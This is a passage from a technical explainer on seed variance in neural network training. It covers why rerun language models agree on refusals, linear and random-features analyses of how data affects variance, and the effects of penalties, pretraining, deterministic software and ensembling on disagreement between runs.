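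The researchers also pretrained two models that shared only the starting weights or only the data order with a given released run. Pairs with the same starting weights correlated at 0.822, pairs with the same data order at 0.822, and pairs that shared neither at 0.823. Neither source of randomness had a detectable effect on its own, but a small effect could have gone unnoticed because the two pairs that shared only their starting weights had quite different correlations, 0.851 and 0.793.

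The slightly higher correlation between same-seed runs is also uncertain. It depends on three released models, whose pairwise correlations ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. On a separate set of harmless prompts, same-seed runs were less alike than runs with different seeds (0.819 versus 0.851).

### Why the reruns still agreed so much

Amplification doesn't explain why models from separate runs still correlated above 0.8. Their weights had moved almost as far apart as those of unrelated runs, but the models mostly refused the same prompts. They shared their training data, so the data must have determined much of this behaviour, but not all of it.

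The pretraining text probably accounts for only a small part of the agreement. The average correlation between models pretrained on different collections of text was still 0.779. All the models had learned to refuse from the same examples, and some prompts may be easier than others for any model to refuse. The correlation of 0.814 therefore reflects the whole training procedure and the choice of prompts.

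The reruns all repeated released runs from one family of models trained on one collection of text, and the comparison covered only one behaviour. A program judged whether each answer was a refusal, and it often missed refusals. A similar experiment on larger models would take a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues report that each of Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-weight runs took about 15,000 hours on an A100 GPU.

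A nudge experiment would measure amplification more exactly than these reruns, because rounding differences continued in the reruns until the end of training. Gensyn's repeatable training method makes such an experiment possible for a language model of about this size. Researchers could compare the nudged model's predictions with the original's, for both frequent and rare words.

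## Whether more data shrinks the variance

Separately pretrained language models agree on much because they share their training data, and runs of the larger models moved closer together again late in training. Still more data might remove the remaining differences, but that depends on why the runs differ.

If runs differ because several solutions fit the data, new examples reduce the variance only when they rule out some of those solutions. More early case counts, for example, don't improve the forecast of an epidemic's peak if curves with different peaks all fit them.

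If runs differ because training amplifies small differences, more data won't necessarily slow their divergence. The rate of divergence depends on the learning rate and the curvature of the loss, and neither has to fall when the training set grows. The runs may also have longer to separate, since ten times as many examples mean ten times as many steps per epoch. But more data can still make the runs end closer together, as the cubic loss did with runs that had moved far apart.

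A fall in seed variance is therefore compatible with both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers could train both nudged pairs and pairs with different seeds on training sets of several sizes. If disagreement fell equally in both kinds of pair, the data would have narrowed the range of solutions without making training less sensitive. If it fell faster in the nudged pairs, training would also have become less sensitive. The experiments below varied only the seed, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

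### A linear model with too few examples

A linear model shows exactly how data removes variance when nothing amplifies small differences between runs. Its output for an input $x$ is $w\cdot x$, where the weights $w$ and the input $x$ are lists of $p$ numbers. With a squared loss, a training example $x_i$ with the correct answer $y_i$ has the gradient $(w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$, so each update changes the weights only by a weighted sum of training inputs.

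Suppose the $n \le p$ training examples point in independent directions. Training to a perfect fit gives every run the same values for the part of the weights that lies along those directions. The part perpendicular to all the examples keeps its starting value. Two runs therefore differ in their answers to a new input only through $w_0\cdot x_\perp$, where $w_0$ is the starting weights and $x_\perp$ is the part of the new input perpendicular to all the training examples.

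Let each starting weight have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the answer over seeds is then $\sigma^2\|x_\perp\|^2$. To find its typical size, rotate the coordinates so that $n$ of the $p$ axes span the training inputs. If the examples point in random directions, each axis carries on average $1/p$ of the squared length of a new input, and $p-n$ axes remain outside:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big)=\sigma^2\|x_\perp\|^2\approx\sigma^2\|x\|^2\,\frac{p-n}{p}$$

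The variance falls by half when $n=p/2$ and reaches zero when $n=p$. The standard deviation falls more slowly at first. A model with 1,000 weights needs 500 examples to halve the variance but 750 to halve the standard deviation.

### Directions that the training inputs never cover

The result changes if all the training inputs lie in a subspace, meaning that they vary in only some of the possible directions. Suppose the model has 1,000 weights but the training inputs vary in only 600 directions. The table gives the share of the original variance that remains:

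| Training examples | Inputs in all directions, typical new input | Inputs in 600 directions, new input of the same kind | Inputs in 600 directions, new input outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| 600 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

After 600 examples, the runs would give the same outputs on an ordinary held-out test, because its inputs come from the same subspace. On an input entirely outside the subspace, the runs still differ as much as they did before training, and a million more examples from within it would not change that. A single example from outside the subspace would remove the variance in one more direction. In the two-weight model, the inputs (2, 2) and (3, 3) add nothing to (1, 1), but adding an example with the input (1, 0) would determine both weights.

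Real inputs usually vary at least a little in a given direction, so the length of training matters. If their standard deviation in some direction is 0.01 around a mean of zero, the curvature of the average loss in that direction is 0.0001. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes only one part in 100,000 of what remains of the starting value. About 82% of the variance between runs is left after 10,000 steps, and 14% after 100,000. More examples of the same kind would not change the curvature, so they would not increase the progress per step.

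Adding distinct examples and training longer on the same examples can have different effects, because new examples can change which solutions fit, whereas longer training brings a run closer to a solution that already fits. The two are easy to confuse because a larger training set usually also means more steps. In language-model pretraining, for example, later steps mostly train on new text.

### Separating the seed from the data

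In the formula above, adding weights to the model without adding examples leaves a larger share of each input undetermined. Yet Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) found in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* that wider networks varied less across seeds.

They trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, using 100 networks for each width to vary both the seed and the training set. They then split the variance of the predictions into two parts:

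$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(f\mid D)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[f\mid D]\big)$$

Here $D$ is the training set and $P$ stands for the random choices a seed controls. The first term is the variance over seeds on a fixed training set, averaged over training sets. The second is the variance across training sets after averaging over seeds. Once the networks had more than enough weights to fit the data, the seed term fell with width, while the data term rose slowly and levelled off.

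The starting weights explain the apparent conflict with the linear formula. Neal and colleagues used a standard convention that draws smaller starting weights for larger models. In their linear analysis, each starting weight has a variance of $1/p$, so for inputs of fixed length the seed variance is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p}\Big(1-\frac{n}{p}\Big)$$

This variance is zero at $p=n$, rises until $p=2n$, and then falls towards zero. A larger model has more undetermined directions, but its starting weights contribute less in each.

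Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, object that this split can assign the variance to the wrong cause. Consider two seeds and two training sets that give these predictions for one input:

| | Training set A | Training set B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Seed 2 | −1 | 1 |

For both training sets, the prediction has mean 0 and variance 1 over seeds, so the split attributes all the variance to the seed. If we fix the seed first instead, the split attributes all of it to the data. But neither has an effect by itself, because the prediction depends on the combination. The symmetric version gives the combination its own term, $V_{PD}$, alongside $V_P$ for the seed alone and $V_D$ for the data alone.

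Retraining a network on the same data gives a seed variance of $V_P+V_{PD}$, which is what Neal and colleagues measured. The objection affects what we can conclude about the cause. If most of the seed variance is in $V_{PD}$, a seed's effect depends on which examples the network sees.

### How more data can raise the variance

Neal and colleagues also state that shrinking a training set can only increase the variance. They didn't test this, and it is false for the random-features model, whose first layer keeps its random starting values. Adlam and Pennington calculated this model's variance in the limit where the numbers of inputs, examples and hidden units are all large. With no penalty on large weights, $V_{PD}$ grows without limit as the number of examples approaches the number of hidden units. That point is the interpolation threshold, where the network can only just fit every example.

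We can see why in a simpler version with $k$ hidden units that compute $w_j\cdot x$, where the entries of each $w_j$ are independent draws with variance 1. Take $n$ training inputs of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, with labels of 1 or −1. The new input also has length 1 and is perpendicular to all of them, so the labels reveal nothing about it. If training picks the smallest second-layer weights that give the best fit, the standard formula for the average inverse of a random matrix gives the seed variance of the new answer:

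$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{n}{k-n-1}\ \text{ for } n<k-1,\qquad \mathrm{Var}=\frac{k}{n-k-1}\ \text{ for } n>k+1$$

With 1,000 hidden units, this gives:

| Training examples | Variance over seeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 110 |
| 1,010 | 111 |
| 1,100 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

With few examples, small weights are enough to fit all the labels. Near the threshold, there are barely enough random hidden units to fit them all, so a fit requires very large weights, and their effect on the new input depends on the seed. Well beyond the threshold, the network no longer fits each label exactly and the weights shrink again. The plain linear model has no such peak in variance because its seed changes only the starting weights, while the seed in the random-features model also determines what the hidden units respond to.

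Going from 100 to 900 examples therefore increases the seed variance about eightyfold, even though training does not amplify differences between runs. Practitioners usually work far from the threshold or prevent very large weights, so they are unlikely to see a peak this sharp.

### How the variance scales with size

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, measured the same peak in networks with every layer trained. They trained networks of each size 20 times to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, each reduced to ten numbers. The variation between runs peaked near the smallest size that could fit the training set, then fell steadily as the networks grew.

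For large networks, they argue that the typical deviation of a run's output from the average over runs shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of weights. The extra test error that this deviation causes shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$. A network with 16 times as many weights would have half the deviation and a quarter of the extra error. The measurements roughly fit this. When the researchers fitted the exponent for the extra error, they got −0.42 instead of −0.5.

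The extra error can be large. For a small convolutional network just above the threshold, single runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 67% to 72% accuracy, while combining 20 runs by averaging their outputs gave about 80.6%. The widest single networks reached about 77.5%.

Making a network wider cannot remove all of the variance, however. Before training, a network computes a random function whose size hardly depends on the width. Training removes this function's influence near the training examples but not far from them. Because the training set is finite, Geiger and colleagues expect some seed variance to remain even in an infinitely wide network, though it was negligible in their experiments. This remaining variance corresponds to the undetermined directions of the linear model, and removing it requires examples that cover those directions.

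Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, varied the number of training examples directly. Their networks learned polynomial functions without label noise. For each setting they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 sets of starting weights. They subtracted each network's untrained output, so every run began with an output of zero and the remaining seed variance came from differences in how the networks responded to training.

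As the training set grew, the share of the error due to starting weights rose. It reached one half at a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt N$, where $N$ now means the width of a layer. The scaling follows from two terms. The error of an infinitely wide network on this task falls as $1/P^2$, where $P$ is the number of examples, while the variance from starting weights is about $1/N$:

$$\text{error}\approx\frac{a}{P^2}+\frac{b}{N}$$

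The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the task. If both are 1 and the width is 10,000, the seed accounts for 1% of the error with 10 examples, 50% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. The seed variance is 0.0001 in all three cases, so its rising share of the error is not evidence that runs are moving further apart. More data eventually stop helping a network of fixed width, because they reduce only the other term.

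The square root is specific to this task. If the error of the infinitely wide network fell only as $1/\sqrt P$ and the seed term stayed the same, the two would not become equal until about $N^2$ examples, or 100 million for a width of 10,000. Atanasov and colleagues also found that networks whose hidden units adapt strongly to the task need more data to reach this point than networks whose hidden units barely change, and have less seed variance at any given amount of data. They saw broadly similar behaviour in wide ResNets on CIFAR.

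### Measurements with more and less data

For classifiers, disagreement between runs usually tracks the error rate on ordinary test data, so data that reduce errors should also reduce disagreement. When the inputs shift, disagreement can stop tracking the error rate, so we can't assume that data that reduce errors will also reduce disagreement.

The stress tests in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* allow a rough comparison. The ResNet-50 networks learned from ImageNet alone, while the larger BiT networks first learned from a far bigger collection:

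| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: error | 24.1% | 13.8% |
| ImageNet: disagreement | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet: standard deviation of accuracy (points) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ObjectNet: error | 74.1% | 48.0% |
| ObjectNet: disagreement | 50.9% | 25.3% |
| ObjectNet: standard deviation of accuracy (points) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Disagreement fell by more than half on ImageNet and by half on ObjectNet, in both cases proportionally more than the error did. The spread of ObjectNet accuracy nevertheless rose from 0.2 to 0.5 points. The BiT runs gave the same answer more often, but the remaining differences favoured some runs over others. On artificially corrupted photographs, the spread fell from 2.4 to 0.8 points for pixelated images but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 for images with altered contrast.

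These figures can't isolate the effect of data. The BiT networks were also larger, and all 30 runs started from the same pretrained weights, which by itself would make them agree more.

Ginjala and colleagues varied the amount of data while keeping the speech recogniser the same. When they went from 100 to 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings, the standard deviation of their fairness measure across seeds rose by a factor of 1.37. The seed mattered much less at 960 hours, with harder and more varied recordings added. It changed the fairness results more than the audio compression did in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23 at 460 hours.

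This pattern fits the subspace case, where new kinds of example help settle what the existing data leaves open, but more examples of the same kind do not. To check, the researchers trained on a more varied set with the same number of recordings as the 460-hour set. The effects were in the expected direction, but with six seeds neither the effect of variety nor that of quantity was statistically significant.

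The increase between 100 and 460 hours may have another cause. All the runs began from the same trained model, so the spread between them started at zero, and the larger set gave them 4.6 times as many steps to move apart. Training for three epochs on the same 460 hours also increased the spread, by a factor of 1.20 on the main fairness measure and 1.68 on accents, without changing the error rate on ordinary audiobooks.

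In Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs, which started from random weights, longer training instead reduced the differences in true accuracy, probably because it let the slower runs catch up. The speech recognisers started from a good solution and had no such differences to remove. The effect of longer training therefore depends on the starting weights, and we can't infer from either result what new examples would do.

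Jordan also compared networks trained on a fixed fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images with networks trained on all the images but without data augmentation. Both groups averaged 87.5% accuracy, but the runs without augmentation had 3.5 times the variance. Averaging many networks raised accuracy to 91.2% for the runs without augmentation and to 89.8% for the runs on fewer images. Averaging corrects mistakes that only some runs make, so the runs on fewer images probably shared more of their mistakes.

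### Noisy labels

More data is least certain to reduce the variance when some labels are wrong. In the linear model, wrong labels lower accuracy but don't add to the seed variance. All runs fit the same errors and differ only in directions that no label affects, so the errors change every run's answers by the same amount.

In the random-features model, the seed also affects how fitting an error in one label changes predictions on other inputs. Adding noise of variance $s^2$ to each label in the simplified version above increases the seed variance by $n s^2/(k-n-1)$ when $n<k-1$. With 1,000 hidden units, 900 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the increase is 2.3. Adlam and Pennington find the same interaction in their fuller analysis, where noise raises the peak at the threshold but the peak occurs even without noise.

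For classification, consider a task with two classes in which 20% of the training labels are wrong at random. Suppose that each run memorises every label and answers a new input with the label of one similar training example, and that the seed determines which example. Each run is then wrong on 20% of inputs, and two runs disagree on

$$2\times0.2\times0.8=32\%$$

of them. Ten times as many examples would change neither figure, because a fifth of the new labels would also be wrong. If instead each run takes a majority vote among 11 similar examples, it is wrong on only about 1.2% of inputs, and two runs that use different examples disagree on about 2.3%. More data then do help, because they supply more similar examples to average over.

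Networks that memorise noise could therefore keep disagreeing however much data they get, while networks that average it out should come to agree. Real networks probably do some of both, depending on their size and how long they train. Ly and Gong's small MNIST classifier probably had too few weights to memorise tens of thousands of wrong labels, and its nudged pairs disagreed about as rarely with half the labels corrupted as in a test with correct labels. This comparison is loose because other settings may have differed between the two tests.

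## Whether constraints on training shrink the variance

Developers who can't get more data can still change how they train, often to make runs more alike. They may have three distinct goals. Training is repeatable if the same seed always produces the same network. It is consistent if different seeds produce networks that give the same answers. It is correct if those answers are right. The two-weight model shows that a procedure can meet one of these goals without meeting the others.

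### A penalty can make every run agree on a wrong answer

In the two-weight model, any two weights that add up to 2 fit the training example (1, 1), and training never changes the difference between them, which is the answer to the input (1, −1). Now add a small penalty on large weights, often called weight decay:

$$L=\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each step now multiplies the difference between the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the difference shrinks towards zero. With $\lambda=0.01$, both weights end at about 0.995 and the answer to (1, −1) is 0, whatever the seed.

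If the true weights are 1.5 and 0.5, the correct answer is 1, and every run is wrong by the same amount. The penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+3w_2^2)$ would also make all runs agree, but on an answer close to 1. The training example gives no reason to prefer one penalty over the other.

The first penalty still lowers the average error. Without it, starting weights with a standard deviation of 1 give answers with mean 0 and variance 2, so the average squared error is 2 + 1² = 3. With it, the squared error is 1. But the penalty also removes the disagreement between seeds, which was a warning that the data don't determine this answer.

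A penalty guarantees agreement only if the penalised loss has a single lowest point, as in Jordan's regularised linear model. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}x^2$ to the double well moves its two solutions from ±1 to $\pm\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, or about ±0.995 for $\lambda=0.01$, so runs can still end on opposite sides. Deep networks seem closer to the double well, since Summers and Dinneen used weight decay in their main CIFAR-10 experiments and the runs still disagreed on 10.7% of the images.

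### Symmetries, augmentation and extra labels

Developers can also build knowledge about the task into the network. If swapping the two inputs should never change the answer, the two-weight model needs only one shared weight, and every run learns the weights 1 and 1. Those weights are correct only if the order of the inputs really doesn't matter.

Data augmentation introduces the same assumption through added examples, so its effect depends on the original training examples. Swapping the inputs of (1, 1) gives (1, 1), which adds no constraint on the weights. If the training example had been (1, 0) with the answer 1, its swapped copy (0, 1) would have determined the second weight.

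Convolutional networks have a built-in symmetry because they apply the same weights at every position in an image. Summers and Dinneen's networks with one hidden layer disagreed about half as often when the layer was convolutional as when it was fully connected. The symmetry may have ruled out some solutions, but the comparison does not isolate its effect.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee and colleagues train several predictors that fit the labelled examples but disagree on unlabelled inputs from the setting where people will use the system. A few extra labels, collected to separate the predictors, then show which one to keep. In the two-weight model, a label for (1, −1) would separate the solutions because they give different answers there.

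| Training the two-weight model | Repeatable | Consistent over seeds | Correct on (1, −1), if the true weights are 1.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, exact arithmetic | yes | no | only by luck |
| The same, with an equal penalty on both weights | yes | yes | no |
| The same, with one shared weight | yes | yes | no |
| The same, with an extra label for (1, −1) | yes | yes | yes |

### How long the starting weights matter

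A penalty also takes time to work. In the penalised two-weight model at a learning rate of 0.25, each step roughly halves the error on the training example but shrinks the difference between the weights by only 0.25%. The difference takes about 1,840 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value, long after the model has learned the example.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found a similar delay in image classifiers. They varied the overall size of the random starting weights over a 25-fold range and trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds at each size. They then measured the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst starting sizes. With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, although all these networks fitted at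 least 99.5% of their training examples. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged. Other changes had much larger effects:

| Optimiser and settings | Gap, batches of 16 (points) | Gap, batches of 128 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, weight penalty 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
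| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

The researchers explain these results by how much regularisation accumulates over a run. For a weight penalty, this total is $\lambda$ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The same total determines how much the difference between the weights shrinks in the two-weight model, by a factor of about $e^{-\lambda\eta T}$ in $T$ steps. At a batch size of 128, the gap was 17.4 points with a total of 0.94 and less than one point with a total of 4.7. For SGD without a penalty, they use the sum of the squared learning rates divided by the batch size, which explains why the effect of the starting weights lasts longer with large batches. They derive these totals from much simpler networks and don't claim to have proved them for ResNets.

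A standard recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmentation closed the gap completely at a batch size of 128. Das and colleagues compared averages over ten seeds, which can be equal even when the individual networks disagree, so this result doesn't show that different seeds produce the same network.

### Slowing the growth of small differences

Altintas and colleagues tested whether changes to the training procedure could keep a nudged copy in the same basin as the original. They lengthened the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises, from 2% to 20% of training. In other tests, they used batches four times as large, switched to Adam, added weight decay, or replaced the 20-layer ResNet with a wider 8-layer one of similar size.

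The longer warm-up and the wider, shallower network both reduced the loss barriers, while Adam increased them. Warm-up probably helps because a gap between two runs grows more slowly at a lower learning rate. On a ridge with a curvature of −1, the gap grows by 10% per step at a rate of 0.1 but by only 1% at 0.01.

The results for batch size and weight decay are unclear. The main text reports that larger batches made training more stable and weight decay made it less stable, but an appendix reports the opposite for both. The runs with larger batches also lasted 10,000 steps instead of 25,000, which gave differences less time to grow.

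The researchers then combined the wider, shallower network with the longer warm-up. This worked better than either change alone, but nudges at the very start of training still led to barriers. They tried no other combination, so a better one may exist.

Lower learning rates slow the growth of small differences, but Das and colleagues found that they also preserve the effect of the starting weights, which are unrelated in runs with different seeds. This may be one reason why slower training doesn't make runs with different seeds agree. When Summers and Dinneen lowered the maximum learning rate from 0.4 to 0.1, disagreement between runs with different starting weights rose from 10.7% to 11.7%. But it rose by about as much when only the data order varied, so the starting weights can't be the whole reason.

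### Starting from a shared pretrained network

Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained network is usually much more stable than training from random weights. Altintas and colleagues found almost no barriers after small nudges to a fully pretrained ResNet-50, but large ones when they trained the same architecture from scratch. A copy saved after only 0.24% of pretraining behaved more like a network trained from scratch.

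More pretraining did not always help. Besides the BERT results described earlier, they compared two image transformers of the same size. The one with an additional round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high after fine-tuning. Longer pretraining also sometimes made OLMo, a language model with 1 billion weights, less stable during fine-tuning on mathematics problems. They suggest that a network can fit its pretraining data so closely that later changes disrupt it more easily, but they did not test this.

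Sharing a pretrained network also makes the effect of an arbitrary choice, the pretraining seed, harder to see. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, models that shared a pretrained base had much more similar refusal rates than models whose bases came from different seeds. A company that fine-tunes one base ten times may therefore get similar results without learning how much its product depends on the pretraining seed.

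### Making the software repeatable

Repeatable software removes the rounding differences between same-seed reruns. Summers and Dinneen report that cuDNN's repeatable mode reduces training speed by about 15%. With that mode on, networks with different starting weights still disagreed as much as when every source of randomness varied. Repeatable software helps developers find bugs and lets others check a result, but a repeatable run is only one draw from the distribution over seeds.

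Removing several sources of randomness at once can reduce disagreement in some networks. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 five times under each of several conditions:

| What the runs shared | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing (CPU) | 8.0% |
| Data order and augmentation (CPU) | 7.9% |
| Starting weights (CPU) | 5.7% |
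| All of these (GPU) | 3.7% |
| All of these (CPU) | 0% |

On the GPU, the weights of runs that differed only in rounding diverged within 100 steps. The disagreement between these runs was less than half of the full amount, so training amplified the rounding differences less than it did in Summers and Dinneen's networks.

Fixing only the starting weights would be easier, but *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) provides evidence that it may do little to reduce the variance. To speed up training, Jordan's recipe calculates the first layer's starting values from the training images and sets most later filters to copy their input. More than 90% of the starting weights are therefore the same in every run, as calculated from the published architecture. Yet over 10,000 runs, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.157 percentage points, close to the 0.149 of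 his earlier runs with ordinary random weights.

### Averaging over runs and inputs

The most reliable way to reduce disagreement is to average predictions. Summers and Dinneen tested ordinary ensembles and two methods that need only one run. A snapshot ensemble lowers the learning rate to zero and raises it again several times during a run, saves the network at each low point, and averages the saved networks' predictions. Test-time augmentation averages one network's predictions for several altered versions of the same image. They measured disagreement by repeating each whole procedure with new seeds:

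| Method | Training runs needed | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| Ensemble of 2 | 2 | 0.19 | 6.9% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 5 | 0.12 | 4.1% |
| Ensemble of 20 | 20 | 0.11 | 2.0% |
| Snapshot ensemble of 5 | 1 | 0.19 | 6.1% |
| Mirrored and shifted images | 1 | 0.19 | 6.9% |
| Snapshots and altered images together | 1 | 0.16 | 4.6% |

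Averaging $N$ independent outputs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt N$. The share of images close enough to a decision boundary for the seed to change the predicted class should shrink about as fast. This predicts 4.8% disagreement for ensembles of 5 and 2.4% for ensembles of 20, slightly more than the measured values.

The last method in the table needs no extra training, but its predictions require much more computation. Five saved networks must each process 162 mirrored and shifted versions of every image, making 810 predictions per image. The gains also depended on the task. On ImageNet, a similar combination reduced disagreement from 20.7% to 13.1%, but snapshot ensembles did not help on MNIST. In a small language model, they reduced disagreement but made the predictions less accurate.

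Averaging can make runs agree faster than it makes them right. Jordan compared 10,000 runs with and without test-time augmentation:

| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 93.25% | 94.01% |
| Standard deviation of test-set accuracy (points) | 0.157 | 0.128 |
| Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy (points) | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Class-wise calibration error | 0.031 | 0.053 |

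The rise in calibration error means the share of runs choosing a class matched less closely how often that class was correct. In the earlier group of three cats and seven dogs, 30% of runs label each image "cat", and the error rate and disagreement are both 42%. If averaging lowers that share to 20%, the error rate falls to 38%, but disagreement falls further, to 32%. Anyone using disagreement to find uncertain cases would then underestimate the error.

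Bhojanapalli and colleagues instead changed the loss function so that one finished network would depend less on its seed. Write $p$ and $q$ for the probabilities that two networks give to the classes. They can choose different labels only if

$$\sum_j |p_j-q_j| \;\ge\; p_{\text{first}}-p_{\text{second}}$$

where the right-hand side is the gap between the first network's two most likely classes. One of their penalties discourages evenly spread probabilities, which widens this gap. The other reduces the left-hand side by training two networks together and penalising differences between their predictions, after which the developer keeps only one of them. They report that both methods reduce disagreement and sometimes improve accuracy.

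Making networks more confident is not enough to make them agree. Two networks that give "cat" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 still disagree if training pushes these to 0.9 and 0.1. Training two networks together addresses the disagreement more directly, but it roughly doubles the computation, and the pair can still agree on a wrong answer.

### What the failed attempts suggest

Summers and Dinneen also list methods that did not reduce the variation between runs:

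- They varied the length of training from 50 to 2,000 epochs. Disagreement stayed between 10.6% and 11.4%.
- They tried momentum values from 0 to 0.999, and Adam instead of SGD.
- They limited the size of the gradients, in case a few very large ones were causing the instability.
- They averaged the weights over the course of a run, which earlier researchers had found helpful for language tasks. The original method failed to train well, and a modified version varied as much as before.
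- They averaged gradients over random points near the current weights, to make each step less sensitive to their exact values.

All of these change how the weights move, while the successful methods mostly average predictions. This seems to count against amplification as the cause of the variance, but only slowing the amplification might have no visible effect in such long runs. If a one-bit difference grew by 0.1% per step, instead of the 1% in the earlier example, it would still reach order one after about 21,400 steps, less than halfway through a 49,000-step run. A method could therefore slow the growth tenfold without changing the final disagreement. Ly and Gong reduced disagreement between nudged networks, but they used a learning rate 100 times lower.

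Changing the width of the network gives a clearer answer. Summers and Dinneen trained versions of their 14-layer ResNet from an eighth of the normal width to eight times it, both with all sources of randomness varied and with only one bit changed:

| Width | Disagreement, all sources varied | Disagreement, one bit changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| 1/2 | 15.8% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
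| 2 | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Disagreement fell about tenfold in both columns. The researchers note that this may simply reflect the higher accuracy of wider networks, since disagreement usually matches error. Either way, a one-bit change in the widest networks still caused as much disagreement as a new seed. If width had worked by damping amplification, the one-bit change should have caused less. Width therefore affected how much the finished networks could differ, which the underspecification explanation attributes to the range of available solutions.
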